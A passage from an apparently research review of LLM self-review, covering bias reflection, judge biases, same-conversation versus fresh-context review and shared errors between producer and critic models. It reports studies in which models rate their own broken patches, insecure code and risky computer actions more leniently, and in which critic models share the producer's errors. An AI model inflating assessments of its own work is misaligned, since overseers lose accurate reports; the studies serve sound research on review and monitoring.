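| Question about the earlier answer | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it Democratic- or Republican-aligned? | 100% / 78.7% | 5.5% / 100% | 92.7% / 2.0% |
| Is it moderate? | 1.0% / 99.7% | 0% / 100% | 6.3% / 96.0% |
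| Is it Democratic-aligned, Republican-aligned or moderate? | 100% / 87.7% | 44.0% / 100% | 74.3% / 25.0% |
| How probable is each label? | 6.2% / 86.0% | 23.3% / 95.3% | 14.3% / 81.3% |

GPT-4o-mini labelled the same partisan answers partisan or moderate depending on which word the question suggested. Llama labelled nearly everything partisan when asked about party alignment, so its 92.7% is weak evidence of good judgement. The answer options also affected how many offensive translations GPT-4o-mini caught. It caught 29.3% when it had to label translations "safe" or "unsafe", and 75.8% when it had to either refuse or repeat the translation.

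The political test was also fairly easy, because Liu and colleagues had obtained moderate answers by prompting the models to consider both Democratic and Republican viewpoints. A critic could therefore do well by checking whether a text mentioned both parties. Gender bias was more open to dispute, and Gemini's output justified calling a flight attendant "she" on the grounds that language mirrors reality.

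In a control on the translation task, the models judged the French sentence alone, to test whether they needed a draft translation. With each model's best prompt in each condition, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate when it reviewed the translation (87.2% against 80.1%), while Gemini (73.4% against 69.4%) and Llama (69.3% against 55.6%) were more accurate without it. For those two models, the benefit came from asking about safety, and reviewing the translation lowered accuracy.

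### Interrupting a stereotyped line of reasoning

Most of the other evidence on social bias uses BBQ, a multiple-choice test. In one of its stories, a Muslim and a Mormon flee a crime scene shortly before a bomb explodes, and the model is asked who probably planted it. The right answer is "not enough info". Other versions of the stories contain the answer, so a model can't get full marks by always answering "not enough info".

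Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, planted a stereotyped step in a model's reasoning, for example that chief executives need to be dominant and so the male candidate fits better. The models then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But" in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, but usually reached the biased conclusion anyway. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the way a model predicts each step from everything before it, which makes it more likely to justify a stereotype already in the text. Models similarly failed to correct the planted arithmetic errors when these appeared in their own turns.

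Feng and colleagues took four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and, without training them further, asked them to correct their finished answers in a separate step. Each model's average score over eight tests fell, by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BBQ fell from 90.6% to 63.7%.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 BBQ questions. For each question $x$, they had a biased answer $y^-$ from the untrained model, an unbiased answer $y^+$ from GPT-4o and an instruction $t$ to remove bias. The training minimises

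$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(y^+\mid x)+\log\pi(y^+\mid x,y^-,t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a text. The first term trains the model to write the unbiased answer directly, and the second trains it to do so after seeing the biased one. A later stage keeps the opening steps of the reasoning fixed and makes an unbiased continuation more likely than a biased one. Finally, the model revises its answers to 5,000 unlabelled questions and trains on the last revision when the last three agree.

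The average score rose from 77.5 to 81.7 without a review and to 82.1 with one. Review was no longer harmful and helped slightly, but nearly all of the gain was already in the first answers.

On 1,000 BBQ questions with no planted step, errors fell by 70.8% after training, from 89 to 26. *BiasTrace* (2026) points out that a wrong BBQ answer isn't always stereotyped and can be a generic failure, such as choosing "unknown" when the story gives the answer. Feng and colleagues found stereotyped steps in 29.2% of the wrong answers before training (26 answers) and 23.1% afterwards (6 answers). Errors with stereotyped steps therefore fell by 20, and errors without them fell by 43. Stereotyped errors became much rarer, but most of the total fall came from better answers in general, on the kind of question used in training.

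#### Training without corrections

To test whether the correction examples mattered, Feng and colleagues trained a version of the model with only the first term of the formula. It averaged 78.3 when answering directly, close to the 80.6 averaged by the version trained with both terms. When asked to correct itself, it fell to 44.2, while the version trained with both terms rose to 80.9.

The 34.1-point fall shows that practice at correcting matters. On BBQ, the accuracy of the version without correction examples fell from 94.2% to 24.3%, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. Failing to notice bias wouldn't cause that, so the model was probably abandoning right answers whenever a prompt asked for a correction.

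In a more relevant test, with planted stereotypes, the version with correction examples scored 96.1% on BBQ, against 92.8% for the version without them. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyped sentences that was not used in training, it scored 61.6% against 56.1%. But its lead on CrowS-Pairs was 8.0 points without planted stereotypes, so the lead shrank to 5.5 points when there were planted stereotypes to correct.

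Feng and colleagues also report that the method works on Llama-3.1-8B. But at three of the four training stages, Llama's direct-answer scores are identical to Qwen3-8B's on all eight tests. Two different models would not match exactly on so many scores, so the replication needs checking.

### Attitudes inside the network

A model might give neutral answers after reflection while its internal associations stay the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for changes in the activations of four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026). Each prompt described a person by twelve attributes, including race, height and sexual orientation, and the model classified the description as fitting common expectations, contradicting them or impossible to evaluate. The researchers then asked the model to review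 its understanding in a second prompt that repeated the description.

Zhang and colleagues used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words to find a direction $v$ in the activations that separates the two. If $E$ is the activation for the word "person", then $u=E\cdot v$ measures how pleasant the model's representation of that person is. Ideally, replacing "white" with "black" in the text wouldn't change $u$.

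Across all descriptions, the variance of $u$ fell after reflection by an average of 73.4% in Mistral-7B and up to 87.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Two prompts with explicit guidance reduced it by 89.0% and 84.3% on average, while one without guidance reduced it by 69.5%. Switching off single layers around the point where the change began made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on any one layer.

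The results for particular groups look less favourable. For a pair of groups $X$ and $Y$, Zhang and colleagues calculated

$$d=\frac{\bar u_X-\bar u_Y}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of $u$ over both groups. The size of $d$ fell in only 52.9% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 69.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies some biases, but $d$ is a relative measure. If the variance falls by 87.7%, $s$ shrinks to $\sqrt{0.123}\approx0.35$ of its old value. An unchanged $d$ then means that the actual gap between the groups has shrunk by 65%, and $d$ would have to nearly triple before the gap itself grew.

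The models' answers are clearer evidence of uneven treatment. Llama-3-8B first said that some descriptions of people contradicted expectations. After reflection, it changed this answer to "cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of such descriptions of heterosexual people, but for only 48.1% of those of homosexual people. When the descriptions were of tall and short people, reflection made the answers more neutral for both groups.

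The second prompt always asked for reflection, and no control asked only for a repeated description. Some of the smoothing could therefore come from repeating a description later in a longer conversation, whatever the second prompt asked.

### Judges that reconsider their verdicts

Judging biases are easier to check, because an experimenter can attach a misleading cue to an answer known to be wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B for seven biases, with 500 items each. Some of these biases concern presentation, such as preferring longer, more confident or more neatly formatted answers. A judge with bandwagon bias favors an answer when told that most people prefer it, and one with authority bias trusts fabricated citations.

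The judge first gives a verdict without explaining it. The same model then receives the question, the answers, the verdict and a definition of the bias, and reasons about whether that bias affected the verdict. It then judges again with this analysis in its context. Performance improved in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, by as much as 15 points. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position bias, where consistency fell by 1.8 points. On bandwagon bias, Gemma rose from 90.2% to 96.2% and gpt-oss-120b from 88.4% to 92.8%. On formatting, Gemma rose from 91.2% to 95.6%.

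The table gives results from two further experiments with Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are accuracy, except for position bias, where they are how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Bias | First verdict | Told which bias | Told to look for any bias | Verdict called its own | Verdict called another model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0% | 98.6% | 94.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
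| Position | 87.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Bandwagon | 95.4% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Positive tone | 86.4% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Authority | 78.8% | 84.4% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| Confidence | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

The last two columns come from the framing control, in which Yin and colleagues changed only whether the prompt described the verdict as the model's own or a different model's. The difference was never more than 0.8 points, so labelling a verdict as Claude's own did not lead Claude to defend it.

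That result differs from the one in *Deceiving to Enlighten* (Cheng, Ma and Cao, 2024), which found that models reported more bias in a conversation described as one with another model than in one described as their own, and more still when the other model was called a competitor. But reporting more bias doesn't necessarily mean being right more often, and the models in that study were much older. The task also differed, because Claude's critic saw only which answer the judge had picked, without the reasoning behind it, and the judge had written neither answer. The control therefore provides little evidence about a model reviewing its own essay.

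Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning, because the first verdict allowed no explanation and the critic had to reason step by step. The test also rewards suspicion. In the authority items, the wrong answer always had fabricated citations and the right one had none, so a judge could get full marks on them by always choosing the answer without citations, even though a citation is often a good sign in ordinary use.

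Even so, a suspicious critic sometimes missed the bias. When the question was what link Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, Claude's critic recognised that the paper was fraudulent, but decided that the judge had preferred the false answer for its relevance and found no bias. A critic that has to decide why a judge chose an answer can overlook that the answer is wrong. Reconsidering fixed 28 of Claude's 106 errors on authority bias, while a warning before the first verdict fixed 62.

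### When more thinking brings more bias

Reasoning models, which reconsider their answers without a prompt about bias, have a worse record. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three ordinary models with reasoning models of the same family and size. For ambiguous BBQ stories, the bias score is the absolute difference between the share of answers that fit the stereotype and the share that go against it. For clear stories, it is the difference in accuracy between stories whose correct answer fits the stereotype and those whose correct answer goes against it. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result, then the reasoning model's.

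| Models | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 92.9% → 84.3% | 3.4 → 6.6 | 83.6% → 86.2% | 10.8 → 5.9 |
| Llama, 8B | 80.0% → 78.9% | 7.1 → 7.9 | 87.7% → 90.5% | 5.4 → 7.5 |
| Qwen, 32B | 98.7% → 91.7% | 1.0 → 5.2 | 89.7% → 95.4% | 3.7 → 1.2 |

The reasoning models did better when the story contained the answer and worse when it didn't. This may be because they are more likely to name someone. But in ambiguous stories, that tendency also increased the imbalance towards one group. The models in each pair also differ in their training data, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

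Accuracy and bias were stable when the reasoning contained up to two words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", but accuracy fell sharply and bias rose with three or more. These words may not cause the errors, since hard questions could produce both. Of 300 examples that people checked, 85% repeated a stereotype and 74% brought in irrelevant or invented information. Preventing the reasoning models from reasoning made both accuracy and bias worse, although a model trained to reason will naturally do worse without it.

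In *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that began the bomb question correctly, by noting that it knew nothing about either person's motives. It then wrote "Wait", considered what each religious group believes, and chose the Muslim. Overall, they found that reasoning models were more accurate but no less biased. However, their bias score covers only answers that named someone, and the reasoning models gave fewer of these. In the Llama pair, the reasoning model answered 10% of ambiguous questions wrongly, compared with 18% for the other model. About half of each model's wrong answers were stereotyped, so the reasoning model gave fewer stereotyped answers. Luo and colleagues compared the same two models and found that the reasoning model was less accurate, but they used different prompts, which again seems to matter a great deal.

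*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested more recent models for cognitive biases such as anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable non-reasoning models, and if anything slightly more. The experimenters could control the amount of reasoning only in Claude, and its bias stayed flat as they varied that amount from none to several hundred tokens.

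*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) studied political opinions by asking ten models about 20 controversial or personal topics. The models answered directly, then after reasoning, then after reviewing that reasoning, with no request to be neutral. The study scored the strength of each opinion from 0 (neutral) to 1 (extreme), counting refusals as neutral.

Reasoning made six of the ten models more opinionated. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and Qwen2.5-72B's from 0.36 to 0.54, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Reflection had a much smaller effect, lowering the score in eight models by no more than 0.03. For GPT-4o and Qwen, it removed only a small part of the increase from reasoning.

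### Why the translation results were different

In the translation experiment, the models' scores for their own work rose while its quality stayed flat. Reflection on slant has produced real improvements, partly because the prompt usually says what to look for. In the table of Claude's verdicts, naming the bias raised performance by 3.1 points on average, while asking about any bias raised it by 1.8. Luo and colleagues also reduced bias by asking models to check for the two faults they had found. But naming the fault isn't always enough. When Feng and colleagues told small models in a prompt that their answer contained bias or errors, the results got worse.

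The models also need to have learned the norm, and many did so in training. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong judge model has learned how to evaluate fairly but doesn't always do it, which would explain why larger models respond better to an instruction to avoid bias. Such norms can also be easy to apply. A model can replace "he" with "they" without any information about the person, but it has to understand the Yoruba sentence to restore meaning lost in translation. A model may not need to recognise a fault to fix it. In *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024), models made toxic text harmless more often than they correctly identified the better version.

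Neutral answers also tend to score well. A model that answered "unknown" to every BBQ question would get a perfect bias score from Luo and colleagues, and only its zero accuracy on the clear stories would reveal the problem. The attitude study also counts a move to "cannot be evaluated" as an improvement. But groups sometimes differ in relevant ways, such as in their risk of a particular disease, and treating them alike is then a mistake. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) found that most debiasing prompts encourage equal treatment. Prompting models to consider relevant differences helped on questions about how groups should be treated, but changed little on factual ones.

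Most of the studies of slant measured only the output after one review, not the model's own assessment of it. Kour and colleagues came closest to measuring a self-score. They asked models which side they leaned towards and compared the replies with the leaning in the models' other answers. The models often underestimated their bias, especially towards progressive views. None of these studies tracked the gap between stated and actual leaning over repeated reflection, so they don't rule out that a model's answers become more neutral while its rating of its own neutrality rises even faster.

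## The same model reviewing in the same conversation or a fresh one

Starting a new conversation is the easiest way to separate a critic from the producer, because it needs no second model or training. To measure its effect, an experiment must keep the model and the draft the same and change only the conversation. Few have done this. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with a test on computer code.

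### One patch rated in three settings

The test used SWE-bench, a collection of real issues reported to open-source software projects. Khullar and colleagues picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong solutions would be common. A model read the issue and the relevant files, then wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code). The project's own tests then determined whether the patch worked.

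The same model also rated how correct the patch was, on a scale up to 10, in three settings:

- **Same reply:** one request asks for both the patch and the rating.
- **Next turn:** the patch stands in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **New conversation:** the user's message presents the issue and a proposed patch, without naming an author.

A useful reviewer gives working patches higher ratings than broken ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how reliably it does so. If $S_+$ is the rating of a randomly chosen working patch and $S_-$ the rating of a randomly chosen broken one, then

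$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_+>S_-)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(S_+=S_-).$$

A reviewer that always rates the working patch higher has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three working patches get ratings of 7, 8 and 9, and three broken ones get 2, 4 and 6. The working patch has the higher rating in all nine pairings, so the AUROC is 1. If the broken patches' ratings then rise by three points each and the others don't change, the working patch is higher in five pairings and tied in two. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC falls to 6/9, or 0.67.

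The AUROC for the model's own patches was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. This means the model misranked about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100, respectively, counting a tie as half a mistake. The next turn is the cleaner comparison with a new conversation, because the same-reply request also gives the model a second task.

In a caption, Khullar and colleagues attribute these three figures to GPT-5 rating its own patches, but their text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater. Either way, the figures come from a model judging its own code.

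### Which ratings rise

The AUROC depends only on how the ratings rank the patches. It wouldn't change if a model rated everything it had written one point higher, so the fall means that the ratings rose unevenly. Khullar and colleagues found that they rose more for broken patches than for working ones. Working patches may have had less room to rise because they already scored well. Whatever the reason, the effect on a reviewing system is the same, since its job is to catch broken patches.

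Authorship mattered as well as position. When the rater's own turn contained a patch that another model had written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Khullar and colleagues also had many pairs of models rate each other's patches, and found most of the inflation where the writer and the rater were the same model. This counts against the explanation that a follow-up question seems like a milder request than a formal review, because a milder request should raise the ratings of every patch, whoever wrote it.

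A developer who tests a self-reviewing system on a fixed collection of other people's code will see almost no inflation in its scores, and may then set a pass mark that lets through too much of the system's own broken code.

Familiar wording can't explain the inflation by itself either. According to the online summary of *Self-Attribution Bias*, models in a new conversation were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards others'. The wording was just as familiar there. The inflation seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the conversation shows the model as its writer.

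Merely telling a model that it wrote a patch has little effect on how risky it rates the patch. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the security risk of insecure patches on a ten-point scale. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across the three versions.

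Labels had a clearer effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where ten models scored selections of story ideas from 1 to 7. Each selection contained 20 ideas from the same list of 200, so no model's prose style could influence the scores. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. But 0.4 points is about 7% of that scale's range, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point range, so the two findings differ less than they seem to. Labels may also sway judges more on questions of taste.

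In other settings, Khullar and colleagues also found that models tended to rate insecure code and risky actions on a computer as less dangerous when these appeared as their own work. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated insecure patches didn't consistently reduce the effect.

### Sticking to a visible answer

A simpler experiment suggests a mechanism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt then let the model change its answer. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some versions also included made-up advice attributed to a second model.

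Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Kumaran and colleagues also calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. Without advice, its confidence almost exactly matched how often it was right when the first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, Gemma was overconfident by about 21 percentage points, although it had received no new information.

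In a test with very easy questions about which of two numbers is even, the researchers replaced the first answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it in 74.5% of cases, so it wasn't just copying the answer it saw. The stated source of the answer also mattered. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when it saw no answer.

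A label made a large difference here, but hardly any in the test on insecure patches. Perhaps a label can override a conversation that implies the model wrote the draft, but can't make the model treat a draft as its own when the conversation implies nothing about who wrote it. If so, telling a model in the same conversation that someone else wrote the draft might achieve part of what a fresh conversation does. This is a guess from two very different tasks, one with a one-letter answer and the other with a page of code.

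The experiment also points to a risk at the next step of a refinement loop, when the producer receives the critic's comments. When advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, the model's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the stated accuracy of the advice justified if the answer was hidden, and about twice as far if it was visible. A producer may therefore give up its answer too easily when a critic objects, even if it tends to keep that answer when unchallenged. A fresh critic that raises many false alarms could lead it to abandon many correct answers.

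Earlier text can also mislead a component meant to work independently. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a component that infers what the user is asking for from a long conversation. When it could also read the assistant's earlier messages, the success rate fell from 80% to 40% on maths tasks and from 53% to 11% on programming tasks, though these figures come from single trials. Pasting the producer's reasoning into the start of a critic's new conversation may therefore remove much of the benefit of starting fresh.

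### Planted errors in thirty texts

In most refinement loops, the critic has to say what is wrong, not just give a rating. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude wrote 30 texts in Korean, ten each of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each text, 150 in total. Each text contained a false fact, a contradiction, a problem that would arise in use, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission. One planted error made a function for counting business days treat Saturday as a working day.

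Claude then reviewed each text under four conditions, with three runs of each. The table shows the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of reported faults that match a planted error. Recall, $R$, is the share of planted errors that the review found. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only if both are high. An average review in a fresh session reported 4.5 faults, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. That gives a precision of 31%, a recall of 28% and an F1 of about 29%.

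| Review | What the reviewer has | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Text only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | Text and the conversation that produced it | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | Text and the user's original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | As for the single self-review, plus that review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

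The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but it had tested only the first run. Song later rechecked the records and published a correction. In the third run of the single self-review, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded that run because the descriptions might not have been genuine model output.

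The excluded run had an F1 of only 19.4%, and including it would have made the fresh session's lead over a single self-review statistically significant (p = 0.043). Without it, p = 0.26, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The fresh session's lead over one that also had the user's request was not significant either, though it was close (p = 0.057). Only its lead over a second self-review was significant (p = 0.004).

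### Does a second look need a fresh session?

Song concludes that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a fresh session. The evidence for even this narrower claim is weak. The fresh session scored 18.5 points higher than the second self-review in the first run, 2.5 points higher in the second, and 0.2 points lower in the third. The significance test averages the runs and compares the 30 texts, so it can't rule out that the first run was unusually good.

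The instructions differed too. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up mainly about review by a different model, the prompt for the second self-review included an instruction to focus on parts Claude hadn't pointed out before. If Claude obeyed, it left out errors it had already reported and lost marks for them. The fresh reviewer made only one pass, so it had no earlier findings to leave out.

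A fairer comparison counts the errors that two reviews find together. In the first run, the two self-reviews together matched 53 of the 150 planted errors, or 35%. Pairs of fresh reviews matched between 30% and 43%, depending on which runs Song paired. The self-reviews fall inside that range, so these figures are little evidence that the second review has to be a fresh one.

It is also unclear what the self-reviewers saw and how they got the earlier conversation, because Song ran every review through a tool that starts an independent session with nothing carried over, and kept no record of the prompts. The self-reviews were also in Korean, while many of the fresh ones were in English. Claude may reason better in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors looked for Korean keywords and may have missed correct findings in English. The program also counted a finding as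 a false alarm if it identified a real fault that Claude had not deliberately planted.

Song's most useful result may be that changing the conversation had no clear effect on which errors Claude noticed. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. This overlap averaged 52.2% for two fresh reviews, 61.8% for two self-reviews, and 59.9% for one of each. If the earlier conversation had kept Claude from noticing certain errors, the mixed pairs should have overlapped less than pairs of the same kind, but their average fell between the other two.

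Letting the fresh reviewer talk to the author didn't help. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested four versions in which the review continued over several turns, for instance through questions and answers with the author. All four scored significantly below a single fresh review. According to the later follow-up, further rounds increased false alarms by 62% without finding more of the planted errors. However, the single fresh review's F1 in this comparison was 37.6%, close to its best run in the table and nine points above its average there, so the longer reviews may have been compared with an unusually good run.

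*Cross-Context Review* includes an anecdote about natural errors in its own draft, which one session had written. A fresh session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. Another fresh session, focused on the references, found ten more, and seven of the reference entries had wrong or invented author names. The first published version still credited Tsui's study of the blind spot with figures that don't appear in it. Fresh sessions evidently can find real mistakes in a model's work, but the original session never reviewed the same draft, so the anecdote doesn't show that the fresh sessions found more than the original would have.

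### Accepting a correction

The experiment by Guey and Bougault tests a later step, in which a model decides whether to accept a correction to a draft. Models that had written the draft and were still in the same conversation rejected 15.3% of the verified edits, while outside models in new conversations rejected 20.4%. If sharing the conversation made a model more likely to reject corrections, the first figure should have been higher than the second.

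The gap between the two rates was −5.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7. Taken at face value, the interval allows only a little defensiveness, but it reflects only the variation between the 85 drafts and not the choice of outside models, some of which were far stricter than others. For drafts by GPT-4o mini, whose outside judges were the most lenient, the gap was +4.9 points, and its interval reached +14.7.

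Two smaller pilots also found no effect. In one, with 27 drafts and two models, models accepted 84.0% of the edits whether or not they had written the draft. The other was the only part of the study that kept the judging model the same. The prompt described the draft as either the model's own or another model's, and acceptance was 44.3% and 43.5%, respectively. These rates were low because each draft came with several similar edits, and models often rejected one as redundant. This pilot covered only 35 edits to 11 drafts, but its result matches the finding on insecure patches that the stated author makes little difference.

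When authors did reject a good edit, they cited a flaw in it in 38 of their 39 stated reasons. One objected that adding a required name had spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. Guey and Bougault take this as a sign that the authors weren't rejecting edits merely because they preferred the original. This is weak evidence, because a model that favours its own draft could also find a flaw in the edit to justify rejecting it. The study didn't report a matching breakdown of the outsiders' reasons.

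### Why the results differ

Whether a model reviewed its work in the same conversation or a fresh one affected how well it judged that work in the code test, but had no clear effect in the other two experiments. One likely reason is that a model must find the fault itself to rate a broken patch correctly, while an edit that removes a forbidden comma shows it where the fault is and how to fix it. Earlier studies of self-correction also found that models can revise well when the feedback is good. A shared conversation may therefore do more harm when a model searches for faults than when it considers a specific correction, though nobody seems to have tested both tasks on the same drafts.

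Where the errors come from probably matters too. In the code test, the patches contained mistakes the models had made while trying to solve the problem, and the inflation nearly vanished for patches by other models. Song's errors came from separate sessions, so the conversation that produced a text would contain no reasoning that led to the planted mistake and no decision for the model to defend. If the inflation depends on a model's own mistakes, as the code test suggests, an experiment with planted errors would mostly miss it.

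This seems to conflict with Tsui's experiments, where planted errors in a model's own turn were enough to produce a large blind spot. But Tsui let the models continue without asking them to check anything, while Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating. That request can't fully explain the difference, because *The Self-Correction Illusion* found a strong effect of position even when models were told to audit their reasoning. The models also differed, and most of those in the blind spot tests were older open models that didn't reason at length.

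The errors in the correction experiment's drafts were natural but limited in kind. Guey and Bougault used mid-range models, because the strongest ones rarely break such instructions, and told some of them to hurry so that they would make more mistakes. They kept only errors that one small edit could fix, such as a missing title or a forbidden word. Little of a model's output depends on a mistake like that, compared with an approach to a programming problem that it has worked out over many lines.

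Small samples also limit both studies that found no clear effect. In Song's study, the fresh session scored 1.5 F1 points higher than the single self-review, but its own score varied by more than 13 points between runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Where the evidence doesn't settle the choice, it may depend on which option needs less computation, and that can vary. Khullar and colleagues note that a follow-up question in the same conversation is convenient and can reuse computation the model has already done. Song estimates that a fresh review needs about 5,000 tokens or fewer, while production sessions often exceed 50,000, so after a long session the fresh review may well need less computation.

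### Errors that survive a fresh look

The AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high. It suggests that a fresh conversation almost completely solves the problem for code. However, a reader of the online summary of *Self-Attribution Bias* noticed that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower on average than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. If the ratings tracked correctness almost perfectly, the stronger model's patches would normally score higher.

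Models did much worse in a more recent test. In one part of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged finished changes to real software without knowing who had written them. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip.

The two figures measure different things. AUROC measures how well a reviewer ranks patches, and a reviewer can rank them well yet still be wrong half the time if it approves nearly all of them. The faults were probably also harder to see in the newer test. The agents that wrote the code could run and test it before submitting it, so many of the remaining faults were ones their own tests had missed. In the earlier test, each model wrote its patch in a single pass, without trying it out.

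Cuadron and Gupta also had agents build on their own code over 20 successive requests, each in a fresh conversation. When a request left a hidden test failing, the test passed again later in only 14% to 33% of cases. Nobody had asked the agents to look for old mistakes, so this wasn't a test of review. Still, working on their own faulty code with no memory of having written it rarely led the agents to fix it.

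## How often different models share the same errors

A second model may catch errors that the first model misses when it reviews its own output in a fresh conversation. However, it will approve any errors that both models share, which makes a wrong answer appear to have independent support.

### What a shared error does to a review

Suppose a producer gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a critic from another company usually catches 80% of errors. If the two models' errors are independent, the critic misses 20% of the producer's errors, so 2% of all answers are wrong but approved.

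Now suppose the critic shares half of the producer's errors and misses all of them. Among 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The critic passes the 50 shared errors and a fifth of the other 50, so 60 wrong answers get through, or 6% of all answers.

In general, let $e$ be the producer's error rate, $s$ the share of its errors that the critic would also make, and $c$ the critic's catch rate on the rest. The share of answers that are wrong and uncaught is then

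$$u=e\,[\,s+(1-s)(1-c)\,].$$

Making the critic more careful raises $c$ but doesn't change $s$. In this example, even a critic that caught every unshared error would let 5% through.

The critic's approval also makes people too confident in the answers it approves. For simplicity, this example assumes that the critic never rejects a right answer. With independent errors, it approves 920 answers, of which 20 (2.2%) are wrong. With shared errors, it approves 960, of which 60 (6.3%) are wrong, so the real error rate is almost three times what someone who assumes independence would expect. A second critic of the same kind widens this gap. If errors were independent, it would cut the error rate among approved answers to 0.4%, but if it shares the same 50 errors, the rate is still 5.5%.

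*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often different models are wrong when they all agree. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct label. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

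Kohli also converted the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of "effective" votes. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise that number above $1/0.39\approx2.6$. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%).

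Some of these errors are debatable, because people often disagreed about the same items. Ten sampled human labels per item were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, so people evidently share errors on such items too, though less than the models do.

### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. The random rate is lower there because most of the questions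 have ten options.

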